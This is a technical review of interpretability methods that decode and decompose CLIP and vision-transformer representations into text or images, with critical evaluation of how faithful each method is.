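CLIP has no fixed list of classes, unlike an ordinary classifier, because its second network, a text encoder, turns any phrase into a vector that can be compared with the image's vector. Researchers use this shared space to decode CLS tokens into words they choose, even in models trained without text. Others feed the token to an image generator and look at the resulting picture.

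### Matching the final token to phrases

CLIP's training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. In versions with a CLS token, the image vector $e$ is the final CLS token after a normalisation and a linear projection $P$. Its match with a phrase $p$, whose text vector is $t_p$, is their cosine similarity:

$$e = P\,\text{LN}(z_L^0), \qquad \cos(e, t_p) = \frac{e \cdot t_p}{\|e\|\,\|t_p\|}$$

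Decoding means computing the image embedding's similarity to every phrase in a list and returning the phrase with the highest score. CLIP classifies in the same way. Given captions such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a flamingo", it picks the one with the highest similarity, so each caption's vector acts as a row in the class matrix. Decoding with the class captions therefore just repeats the prediction. A high score for another phrase, such as "reeds", means that the embedding points partly in that phrase's direction, but CLIP doesn't use the "reeds" score to compute the "heron" score.

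Tokens from earlier layers need an extra step, because training compares captions only with the final output. One shortcut is to apply the final normalisation and projection to the earlier token anyway, as the logit lens does. With patch tokens, this gives the inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in CLIP-type models. They also found the inversion in a model they trained with SigLIP's loss, which scores each image–caption pair separately, so CLIP's comparison across the batch can't be the only cause. These results are a reason to look for another method for CLS tokens, though they don't show that the shortcut fails there.

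### Reading an earlier token with attention switched off

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, let the remaining layers carry the token to the final space, but cut it off from all other tokens on the way. From layer $i$ onwards they drop the queries and keys and keep only the value map $f_V$ and the MLP:

$$h'_k = f_V(\text{LN}(h_{k-1})) + h_{k-1}, \qquad h_k = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(h'_k)) + h'_k, \qquad k = i, \dots, L$$

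Here $h$ is a single token, either CLS or a patch, and the effect is the same as if it attended only to itself. The method then matches the output to a vocabulary, as for the final token. It requires no training.

It does assume that a token keeps its meaning when it is isolated from other tokens. Every step depends only on this token, so no information from elsewhere in the image can enter. But the layers learned to process tokens that had just mixed with others, so they may turn an isolated token into something that matches a different phrase.

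To see what can go wrong, suppose the CLS token before the last layer is (3, 4), where the first number stands for "heron" and the second for "water", and ignore normalisation and the MLP. The token's value vector is (−2, 2), and that of a patch showing the heron is (4, 0). In the intact model, the token gives 10% of its attention to itself and 90% to the patch.

| | Token | Similarity to "heron" | Similarity to "water" |
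|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After it, intact model | (6.4, 4.2) | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| After it, attention off | (1, 6) | 0.16 | 0.99 |

The decoding gives "water", which led before the last layer, but it exaggerates that lead because it uses the token's own value at full strength instead of one tenth. It also leaves out the step that made the model answer "heron".

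Chen and colleagues measured the shift in CLIP-B/32 as the distance between the average token a layer produces with attention and the average it produces without attention. On all four sets of images, the shift was smaller for CLS tokens than for patch tokens (0.083 against 0.103 on face photographs, for example), and it was largest near the end of the network. This comparison removes attention from one layer at a time, but decoding an early token removes it from every later layer, so the errors can build up.

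To make the layers less sensitive to the shift, they add random noise to the token, with a spread set by the measured distance. They run 100 noisy copies through each layer and average the outputs. The noise can't restore what attention would have added. Adding noise helped a lot in one of their editing experiments and little or not at all in the others.

### What masking and repair show about faithfulness

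To test whether a phrase depends on the object it names, Chen and colleagues used photographs with boxes around labelled objects. They decoded each token, covered every instance of the named object, decoded again and recorded how far the original phrase moved in the ranking. It moved 40% to 120% further than when they covered random areas of the same total size.

The phrases therefore respond to the things they name, which supports the claim that the object can be decoded. But the test doesn't record CLIP's prediction, which could stay the same even when a phrase falls in the ranking, so the result provides little evidence about faithfulness.

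Their repair experiment comes closer, because it changes vectors inside the model and measures the prediction. It tests typographic attacks, in which a word printed on an image makes the model predict that word instead of the object. The researchers took 50 ImageNet photos from each of ten classes and printed the name of another class on each photo. They then decoded the tokens layer by layer and replaced a token with zeros wherever its nearest phrase was on a list of phrases such as "word", "text" or "black letters".

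| Edit | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 54.0% |
| Same number of random tokens set to zero | 99.4% | 51.8% |
| Tokens decoded as text set to zero | 99.2% | 88.8% |

This is causal evidence that the attack worked through the selected tokens. It is weaker evidence about the concept "text", because setting a token to zero deletes everything in it, including whatever did not match the phrase. The random control does not separate the effect of decoding from the effect of location, because random tokens seldom decode as text and also seldom lie on the printed word. A closer control would delete the tokens under the word without decoding anything. If that repaired as many images, the decoding would have contributed only a location. The experiment also mainly tests readings of patches, not of CLS, since 49 of the 50 tokens in each layer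 of this model are patch tokens.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by location alone. In satellite photographs of highways, they replaced tokens that decoded as cars with tokens from photographs of airports that decoded as aircraft. CLIP then classified 73% of the images as airports (95% with the added noise), compared with 18% when they replaced random tokens. But patch tokens gather information from the whole image, so the transplanted tokens may also have carried information about the runway.

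### Writing the final embedding as a sum of words

Matching scores every phrase separately, so the highest-scoring phrases may all mean the same thing. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) instead rebuilds CLIP's final embedding as a weighted sum of a few words and phrases. These are drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many versions of CLIP.

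CLIP's image vectors and text vectors sit in two separate regions of the shared space, so a sum of word vectors can't reach an image vector directly. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from the words, then rescale everything to length one. Writing $\tilde e$ for the resulting image vector and $C$ for the matrix whose columns are the word vectors, they solve

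$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - \tilde e\|_2^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

The first term rewards a sum close to the embedding. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words.

If the word vectors were all at right angles, each word's weight would be $w_j = \max(0,\; c_j \cdot \tilde e - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and overlaps of 0.8 for "heron", 0.5 for "water" and 0.2 for "reeds", the weights would be 0.55, 0.25 and 0. The penalty removes "reeds" even though the embedding points slightly towards it. In practice, the vectors for 15,000 words in 512 dimensions can't all be at right angles, and related words compete for weight, so "reeds" may also disappear because "marsh" already covers it. A missing word is therefore poor evidence that the embedding lacks the concept.

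Because the weights can't be negative, the list can't show that something is absent, even if the prediction depends on its absence. Allowing negative weights brought the sum slightly closer to the embedding, but the words then agreed less well with human captions.

The rebuilt embeddings kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than that of embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the sum captures the meaning of the image and misses only non-semantic noise. That may be right, but accuracy is a lenient test because it requires only that the correct caption scores highest. On ImageNet, accuracy improved considerably once they added the class names to the vocabulary, but listing "merganser" as a concept does little to explain why an image was classified as a merganser.

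The part that the words miss can be written down. If $r$ is the difference between $\tilde e$ and $Cw$, then for a class caption $t_c$

$$t_c \cdot \tilde e = \sum_j w_j\,(t_c \cdot c_j) + t_c \cdot r$$

This is the score that CLIP uses, apart from a constant for each class and a rescaling, both of which come from the centring. If "heron" scores higher than "flamingo" mostly because of $r$, the listed words don't explain the answer, even if they look sensible.

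Bhalla and colleagues also removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the decompositions of face photographs. This lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69% but hardly changed accuracy on gender (97% to 96%). A classifier that receives the rebuilt embedding therefore uses those words. The original CLIP also receives $r$, which may contain more information about glasses. Testing the original CLIP would require subtracting the glasses terms from the original embedding and leaving $r$ in place.

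### Borrowing CLIP's words for another model

Most image classifiers have no text encoder. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect them to CLIP's with a learned map. They pass the same ImageNet images through both models and fit a matrix $M$ and a vector $a$ that predict CLIP's image vector $e(x)$ from the classifier's final vector $y(x)$:

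$$\min_{M,\,a}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\| M y(x) + a - e(x) \big\|_2^2$$

$D$ is the set of training images, and the fitting uses no captions. After fitting, any phrase can be matched against $My + a$. The researchers kept the map simple so that it would change the vector's meaning as little as possible.

With this method, models trained only on ImageNet could sort images into categories described in words. On a few tasks, particularly recognising colours, they beat the larger CLIP model that supplied the text vectors.

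Do the words then describe the classifier or the map? The map can't add information about the image, so any difference between the readings of two images must come from the classifier's own vectors. But the map decides what that difference is called. Before the division by length, the match with phrase $p$ is

$$(My + a)\cdot t_p = (M^\top t_p)\cdot y + a \cdot t_p$$

The first term is a linear probe with weights $M^\top t_p$, fitted to CLIP's vectors instead of human labels. The second term is the same for every image and favours some phrases over others. Like any probe, this probe can confuse things that usually occur together, so a heron on a lawn may decode partly as "water". The fit also doesn't use the classifier's head, so it doesn't favour information that affects the prediction.

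*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which this approach explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". The paper's alternative, TEXTER, finds the six units that contribute most to the predicted class, generates a picture that activates them strongly and decodes that picture instead of the original. For a vision transformer, this worked only when the units came from a sparse autoencoder. The classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures was 99% with those units and 11% with the model's own.

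The same researchers later tested directly whether such phrases affect the prediction. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents a method called FaithTrace. For each phrase, FaithTrace finds the direction $\hat v_p$ in the classifier's own space that most quickly increases the match with the phrase. It then computes how fast the predicted class's logit changes along that direction, which is $w_c \cdot \hat v_p$ for a linear head. If this rate is negative, strengthening the match with the phrase makes the class less likely.

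For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the methods chose from about 130 candidate phrases written by language and vision-language models for the predicted class. The table shows the share of top phrases with a negative score.

| Method | ViT | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 27.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 0.7% | 4.2% |

For about 40% of images, the phrase that best matched the ViT's vector pointed in a direction that lowered the score it was supposed to explain. FaithTrace's figures are low by design, because it picks the phrases with the highest influence scores and the table reports the sign of those same scores.

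The random row is the strangest because most of its phrases lower the predicted class's logit, even though they describe that class. The classifiers may not use those features, or the map may translate the phrases into the wrong directions, since $\hat v_p$ also depends on $M$. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

A positive score shows only what would happen if the vector contained more of the concept, so a phrase can score positively without being true of the image. In one case a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Yamauchi and colleagues point out that most training images of that heron show wetlands, and conclude that the background caused the mistake. This is plausible, but confirming it would require changing the background, or its trace in the vector, and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

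They also moved the vectors by larger steps, up to 32% of their length. In DINO ViT-S/8, moving away from Text-To-Concept's top three phrases reduced confidence in the predicted class by a summed 0.129, about the same as moving away from random candidates (0.132). A drop in confidence after moving away from a phrase therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop for random candidates.

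### Pictures instead of words

A picture can show a shape or a layout that no short phrase describes. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) introduced this kind of decoding for text-to-image systems, in which a text encoder guides a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The method takes the text encoder's output at layer $\ell$, applies the final normalisation and gives the result to the generator:

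$$I = \text{Diff}(\text{LN}(h^\ell))$$

One method is the logit lens with an image generator in place of the classifier head. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the 48-layer CLIP image encoder that guides the generator Kandinsky 2.2. Pictures decoded from the residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30.

They then decoded single components, such as the output of one attention head. A few heads in the last layers gave recognisable pictures, including one of a snake. Many others gave pictures that resembled each other but not the input, and most did not match the pictures from the residual stream. This is probably because the generator learned from complete embeddings, and one head's output is only a small part of an embedding.

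Their remedy, the Diffusion Steering Lens, puts the piece back into a complete embedding. They run the encoder once on the image and once on random noise. For a component with output $x$ on the image and $x^*$ on the noise, they replace the output in the noise run with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

They also fix the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that those components can't react to the change. The generator then draws the final output. What remains is the component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final token itself. (Other researchers describe the direct effects of heads in words.)

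To test the pictures, they pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed it. Removing those heads one after another moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The effect was consistently larger than when they removed random heads, and close to the effect of removing heads chosen by measuring what each removal did. This is good evidence that the pictures identify heads that carry the flower into the embedding. However, the test measured similarity between embeddings, not whether the predicted class changed.

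A single picture needs more caution. Multiplying a contribution by 100 shows its direction but hides its size, so a head with little effect can still produce a clear image. Because the later components are held fixed, the picture also omits any influence that passes through them. In a separate test, removing heads whose pictures closely resembled the input did not always change the output much, and Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate. They also warn that steering can alter the content and that the generator can add details. The method also requires a generator trained for the specific encoder, which most classifiers lack.

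### How the list of phrases shapes the answer

A nearest-phrase search always returns a phrase, even when nothing on the list fits. If the list contains only garden tools, a photograph of a heron will decode as a tool. Similarly, a generator tends to produce a natural-looking picture even from a meaningless vector. The similarity score alone isn't enough to identify a bad match, because some phrases score fairly high for almost any image. It helps to compare the score with the same phrase's scores on unrelated images, and to report no match when they are close.

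The choice of list can matter as much as the choice of method. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) decoded the visual tokens inside language models that accept images, using three sets of reference vectors. With vectors for the language model's fixed vocabulary, an automated judge found a fitting description for 32% of the tokens when the vectors came from the input embeddings and 24% when they came from the output matrix. The figure was 68% with vectors for words inside about three million image captions, as the language model represents them in context. Using only the output matrix would therefore have made about three quarters of the tokens seem unreadable. The judge checked whether the words fitted the image, so these percentages don't show whether the model uses what the words describe.

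The list of phrases can also affect an intervention. In an experiment on hair colour, Chen and colleagues zeroed the layer-12 tokens whose nearest phrase was not about hair, leaving CLS intact. Changing the number of hair phrases or other words changed how many tokens they deleted, which affected accuracy. They got the best results when the two lists were balanced. With too few hair phrases, a token that represents hair can be closest to an unrelated word, so the edit deletes information it was meant to keep.

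## Splitting the final token into the contributions that formed it

A phrase matched to the final CLS token does not show which part of the network or image the match came from. The residual stream lets researchers find out, at least in part, because they can separately examine each addition the layers made to the token.

### The final token as a sum

Write $a_\ell$ for what attention adds to the CLS token in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the MLP adds. Applying the two updates from the first layer to the last gives

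$$z_L^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell$$

The attention terms split further. Each head computes a weighted average of value vectors, and the map that combines the heads is linear, so

$$a_\ell = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} x_i^{\ell,h}, \qquad x_i^{\ell,h} = \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}^i)$$

$\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value map with its part of the output map. The formula omits biases, which add the same amount for every image. For ViT-B/16, the sum has 28,368 attention terms (12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens), 12 MLP terms and the starting value. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to study CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Adding up a head's terms over all tokens gives that head's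 contribution, and adding up a token position's terms over all heads and layers gives that position's contribution.

The final normalisation seems to get in the way, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole token. For any one image, though, that quantity is just a number. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and spread of the numbers in the final token, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scales and shifts,

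$$\text{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. After running the image once and recording $\mu$ and $s$, a researcher can apply the same scaling to every contribution $c_j$:

$$e = \sum_j P\Big(\frac{\gamma \odot c_j}{s}\Big) + P\Big(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{s}\Big)$$

Gandelsman and colleagues include $\gamma/s$ in the projection $P$ and divide the last term equally among the attention terms. The sum is exact for the image as the model processed it. But actually removing a contribution would also change $s$, which would rescale all the others.

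Each term on the right is a vector in CLIP's shared space, so its dot product with a caption's vector is its share of that caption's score, apart from a division by length that is the same for all terms. In an ordinary classifier, the row $w_c$ replaces the caption's vector. This split is exact, but describing a term by its best-matching phrase assumes that captions can be meaningfully compared with individual terms, and CLIP was trained to compare them only with complete embeddings.

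### Four contributions to one logit

Suppose a token has two numbers, and the class matrix has the row (2, 1) for heron and the row (0, 2) for flamingo. The contributions below already include the scaling.

| Contribution | Vector | Heron | Flamingo | Heron minus flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value and constants | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Head A, from patches showing the bird | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
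| Head B, from patches showing water | (0.3, 0.9) | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| All MLPs | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Total | (1.0, 1.3) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

Head B supplies almost half of the heron logit, but it adds even more to the flamingo logit. Without head B, heron would lead by 1.0 instead of 0.7, so the water doesn't explain why the model chose heron over flamingo. An explanation of why one class beat another should therefore use the last column.

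A contribution can also be large without depending much on the image. If head B adds (0.3, 0.8) on average across images, replacing its contribution with that average lowers the heron logit by only 0.1. This replacement, called mean ablation, removes only the part of the contribution specific to the image.

### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of three CLIP models under mean ablation. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs at once with their means lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing those of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

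The experiment shows that almost all the image-specific content reaches the CLS token through late attention heads, which is a good reason to describe those heads first. But CLIP may still need its MLPs, because these figures measure only direct effects, and the MLPs' outputs reached the later layers unchanged.

### TextSpan: naming what a head adds

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues developed for this purpose, looks for a short list of phrases that account for how one head's contribution varies from image to image. It starts with the head's contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for $K$ images and the text vectors $r_1, \dots, r_M$ of a pool of phrases, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span. It then repeats three steps:

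1. For every phrase, compute the products $r_j \cdot c_k$ over all images and choose the phrase $j^*$ whose products have the highest variance.
2. Remove that phrase's direction from every head output: $c_k \leftarrow c_k - \dfrac{c_k \cdot r_{j^*}}{\|r_{j^*}\|^2}\, r_{j^*}$.
3. Remove the same direction from every phrase vector, then return to the first step.

The removal steps prevent the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "beach" at (1, 0), "seaside" at (0.9, 0.44) and "night" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "beach", about 7.5 for "seaside" and 1 for "night", so TextSpan picks "beach" first. Ranking by these variances alone would put "seaside" second. But after TextSpan removes the "beach" direction, "seaside" has a variance of only 0.19, so TextSpan picks "night" next.

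The pool had 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. The researchers used 60 of them for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto that head's sentences, and replaced all other contributions with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model. Common English words and random vectors gave lower accuracy at every list length. The sentences therefore span most of what these heads contribute to classification, but this result depends on all 60, and people usually label a head from its first five.

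Some of those short lists are strikingly uniform. The layers here count from 0, so the last four are 20 to 23.

| Head | Label | Some of its first five phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographical location | Arizona desert; Alberta, Canada; Seoul, South Korea |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | six subjects; four people; the number 10 |
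| Layer 20, head 10 | No clear label | a bowl; nostalgic pathways; a laptop |

The pool of sentences may explain some of this uniformity. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the kinds that had appeared, including colours and letters. A head that responds to printed text in general can then be described by five different letters, because the pool contains so many.

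Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some heads have no clear label, and they suggest three explanations. The head may not represent any coherent property, the pool of phrases may lack the right one, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a more recent method that avoids the choice of images by finding the main directions of each head's $W_{VO}$ matrix and matching them to concepts. This describes what the head can add, which may differ from what it adds for the photographs of interest.

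### Removing the heads that describe places

A head's label is more useful if it predicts what happens when the head is removed. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. The background is a spurious cue, and CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They chose the heads whose phrases described locations, replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

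| Heads replaced | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The row for random heads gives the best of five draws, so it is a demanding comparison. In ViT-L/14, removing random heads improved accuracy by 10 points, compared with 25 for the location heads. Some heads seem to hurt some tasks. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single CLIP head could raise average recall in a retrieval task by up to 1.2%. Better accuracy after a removal is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the improvement clearly exceeds that from random heads. It does in ViT-L/14, by 15 points, so the location heads as a group probably did carry information about the background into the prediction.

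### Models without a text encoder

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to models such as DeiT, DINO and Swin, which restricts attention to windows and progressively merges patches. Because deriving a new formula for each design would be laborious, their program, RepDecompose, works backwards through the computation from the final representation, splitting it at every linear step and stopping at nonlinear ones.

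The resulting pieces lie in the model's own space, so the second part of the method, CompAlign, learns to translate them into CLIP's. Moayeri and colleagues had used one linear map for the final vector. CompAlign gives each component $i$ its own map $f_i$ and trains them together so that the translated pieces add up to a vector in the direction of CLIP's embedding $e$:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_n}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, e\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i^\top f_i - I\big\|_F$$

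Without the second term, the maps could enlarge a minor feature of one head and shrink a major feature of another, as long as the total still matched. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that the longer of two vectors never becomes the shorter one, even when the two go through different maps. Vectors of equal length must then stay equal in length, so each map can only rotate or reflect vectors and scale them by a factor that all the maps share. The second term pushes the maps towards this form, with a factor of 1.

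To check the translation, they named the components of DeiT-B/16 in two ways. TextSpan first chose ten class names for each component using DeiT's own class matrix, which needs no translation, and then chose ten using the translated contributions and CLIP's vectors for the same names. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the second term and 8% with a single map. Ten names drawn at random from a thousand would match 1% of the time, so the translation preserves some information about the components. But most of the names differed, and not all of the differences were near-synonyms. For example, one component that was linked to wardrobes, desks and bathtubs using DeiT's own matrix also received "snorkel" and "red wolf" after translation.

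Single labels also suit these models less well than they suit CLIP. When the researchers mean-ablated layers one by one from the last, accuracy in CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. In the models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half the layers had been ablated, which suggests that many components carry similar information. The researchers therefore scored every component for every feature. For "location", the score is the correlation, across images, between the component's projection onto words such as "beach" and "forest" and the whole representation's projection onto the same words. Because correlation ignores size, a high score shows that the component varies with the rest of the model, but not that it supplies much of the feature.

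Removing the ten components most specific to location still raised worst-group accuracy on a rebuilt version of Waterbirds, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 83.4% to 87.1% in Swin. DINOv2 had little room to improve and rose only from 96.7% to 97.8%. The comparison is with the intact models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from removing random components.

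### Following single patches into the token

The terms $x_i^{\ell,h}$ also show where in the image a contribution came from. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sums one patch's terms over the heads of a single layer, projects the sum into CLIP's space and compares it with text. This gives another way to make a patch map, and it avoids the final patch tokens, which Schaffer and colleagues found to be inverted in CLIP.

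The researchers tested both kinds of map on photographs with boxes around labelled objects. Region accuracy measures how often the average vector inside a box best matches the object's name. Pointing accuracy measures how often the patch that best matches the name lies inside the box.

| Model | Vectors | Region accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 19.9% |
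| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Last-layer contributions to CLS | 43.1% | 65.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Final patch tokens | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Last-layer contributions to CLS | 47.1% | 68.9% |

In ViT-B/16, final patch tokens matched the object's name slightly better outside the box than inside it, consistent with the inverted maps, while the contributions matched it better inside. Value vectors from the last layer, without the CLS token's attention weights, reached a region accuracy of only 8.4%, so the result depends on the weights. The attention output for the patch tokens reached 35.7%, but adding it to the existing patch tokens reduced this to 15.1%. The last layer therefore contains information about the object, but this information becomes hard to read once it mixes with what the patch tokens already contained.

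Liu and colleagues then used the contributions to divide images into labelled regions. They measured overlap with the correct regions on a 100-point scale, averaged across five datasets. The contributions scored 25.6 when read directly, compared with 11.9 for final patch tokens. The complete method, which also spreads information between similar patches, scored 39.8. Spreading alone scored 37.5, so the contributions added 2.3 points.

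These localisation tests show that a patch's contribution usually describes what is in that part of the image, but not that the prediction would change without it. The formula also leaves out the final normalisation, so calculating exact shares of a logit requires putting that scaling back.

### Testing the labels

Naming what a list of phrases has in common takes a lot of judgement. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT assign the labels and computed two scores for six CLIP models. The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share a label, and zero means that no two heads do. The association score is the proportion of heads for which people judged at least three phrases to fit the label.

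*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) introduced a finer measure, the Concept Consistency Score, which counts how many of a head's first five phrases fit its label. A phrase counts only if three language models all agree that it fits. The last two columns below come from this score.

| CLIP model and training data | Entanglement | At least three fit (people, 2024) | At least three fit (language models, 2025) | All five fit |
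|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.44 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.52 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.50 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 0.54 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.36 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 0.34 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The larger models have less entangled labels, and the 2024 paper concludes that they are generally easier to interpret. The two middle columns call for caution because they measure nearly the same thing in the same models, yet give 17% and 77% for ViT-B/16 trained on LAION. The later figures are higher even though they required unanimous agreement among three judges, which should have lowered them. The labels may explain the gap, because some heads with perfect scores in 2025 have labels that almost any phrase would fit, such as "Descriptions", "Subjects" and "Visual". The language models agreed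 well with a human judge on 100 phrases per model, but that checks whether phrases fit the labels, not whether the labels are informative.

Heads with perfect scores can share the same role. Of the 16 heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that scored five out of five, nine are labeled "Locations".

The 2025 paper also tests whether consistent heads matter by setting their attention weights to zero. This disables the heads and so affects later layers too, unlike replacing only their direct contributions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, disabling the heads that scored five lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 object classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Disabling those that scored zero or one lowered it only to 65.4%.

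That comparison favours the consistent heads, because there are more of them. The published shares imply that the researchers disabled ten high-scoring heads in this model and only four low-scoring ones. Still, disabling the low-scoring heads reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy more in three of the six models. The larger ViT-L/14 models lost little accuracy on most object datasets, whichever group was disabled.

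A fairer control disabled equal numbers of random heads, and accuracy fell much less than when the consistent heads were disabled. Depth may explain part of this difference, because six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the last layer, and the paper does not mention drawing the random heads from the same layers. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) matched random heads by layer in a language model, Mistral-7B. Reversing the sign of eight heads associated with country names hurt country answers more than other answers, while reversing the matched random heads had no significant effect.

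The best evidence that a CLIP label describes what a head does comes from disabling the heads labeled with a particular concept. When its location heads were disabled, ViT-B/16's accuracy at identifying the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect.

Madasu and colleagues also link consistent heads to social bias. They matched face photographs to 104 occupations and computed MaxSkew, which rises when some group appears among the top matches more often than expected. Disabling the consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered MaxSkew from 64.6 to 55.6 for race and from 40.2 to 38.2 for gender. Most other models changed by less, and in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 MaxSkew for race rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. They conclude that the heads most useful for accuracy are also the main source of bias. The reported results can't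 establish this because they compare the intact model only with the model without these heads. Disabling other heads might also lower MaxSkew, particularly if it made the matches less accurate.

### A small direct effect can still decide the answer

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to direct effects, which is a serious limitation for anyone explaining a prediction. The sum contains only what components add to the CLS token, but most heads and MLPs also change the patch tokens, which later heads use to compute what they add.

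In the invented example, a head in layer 5 could add nothing to the CLS token but mark the patches that show the bird, which head A in layer 11 then attends to. The earlier head's direct effect would be zero, and the decomposition would attribute the whole effect to head A. But without the earlier head's marks, head A might add nothing, and the logits would become 1.6 for heron and 2.4 for flamingo, which would change the answer.

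Something similar happens with the neurons in CLIP's MLPs, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, show. A neuron's second-order effect is what it adds to the output by way of later attention heads. If neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has activation $p_i$ on token $i$ and output weights $w_n$, this effect is

$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell' > \ell}\,\sum_{h}\,\sum_{i}\; p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\; P\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,w_n$$

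The direct effects of these neurons are negligible, but replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 with their averages reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%.

When the researchers instead replaced the activations and let the rest of the network run, accuracy was higher, at 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for what is missing. The higher figure matters more for a faithful explanation, because it measures how much the model depends on these neurons when the rest of it can adjust. The lower figure measures how much of the output passes through them. Even the second-order effect is incomplete, because the formula keeps the attention weights fixed, while a neuron can also change where later heads attend.

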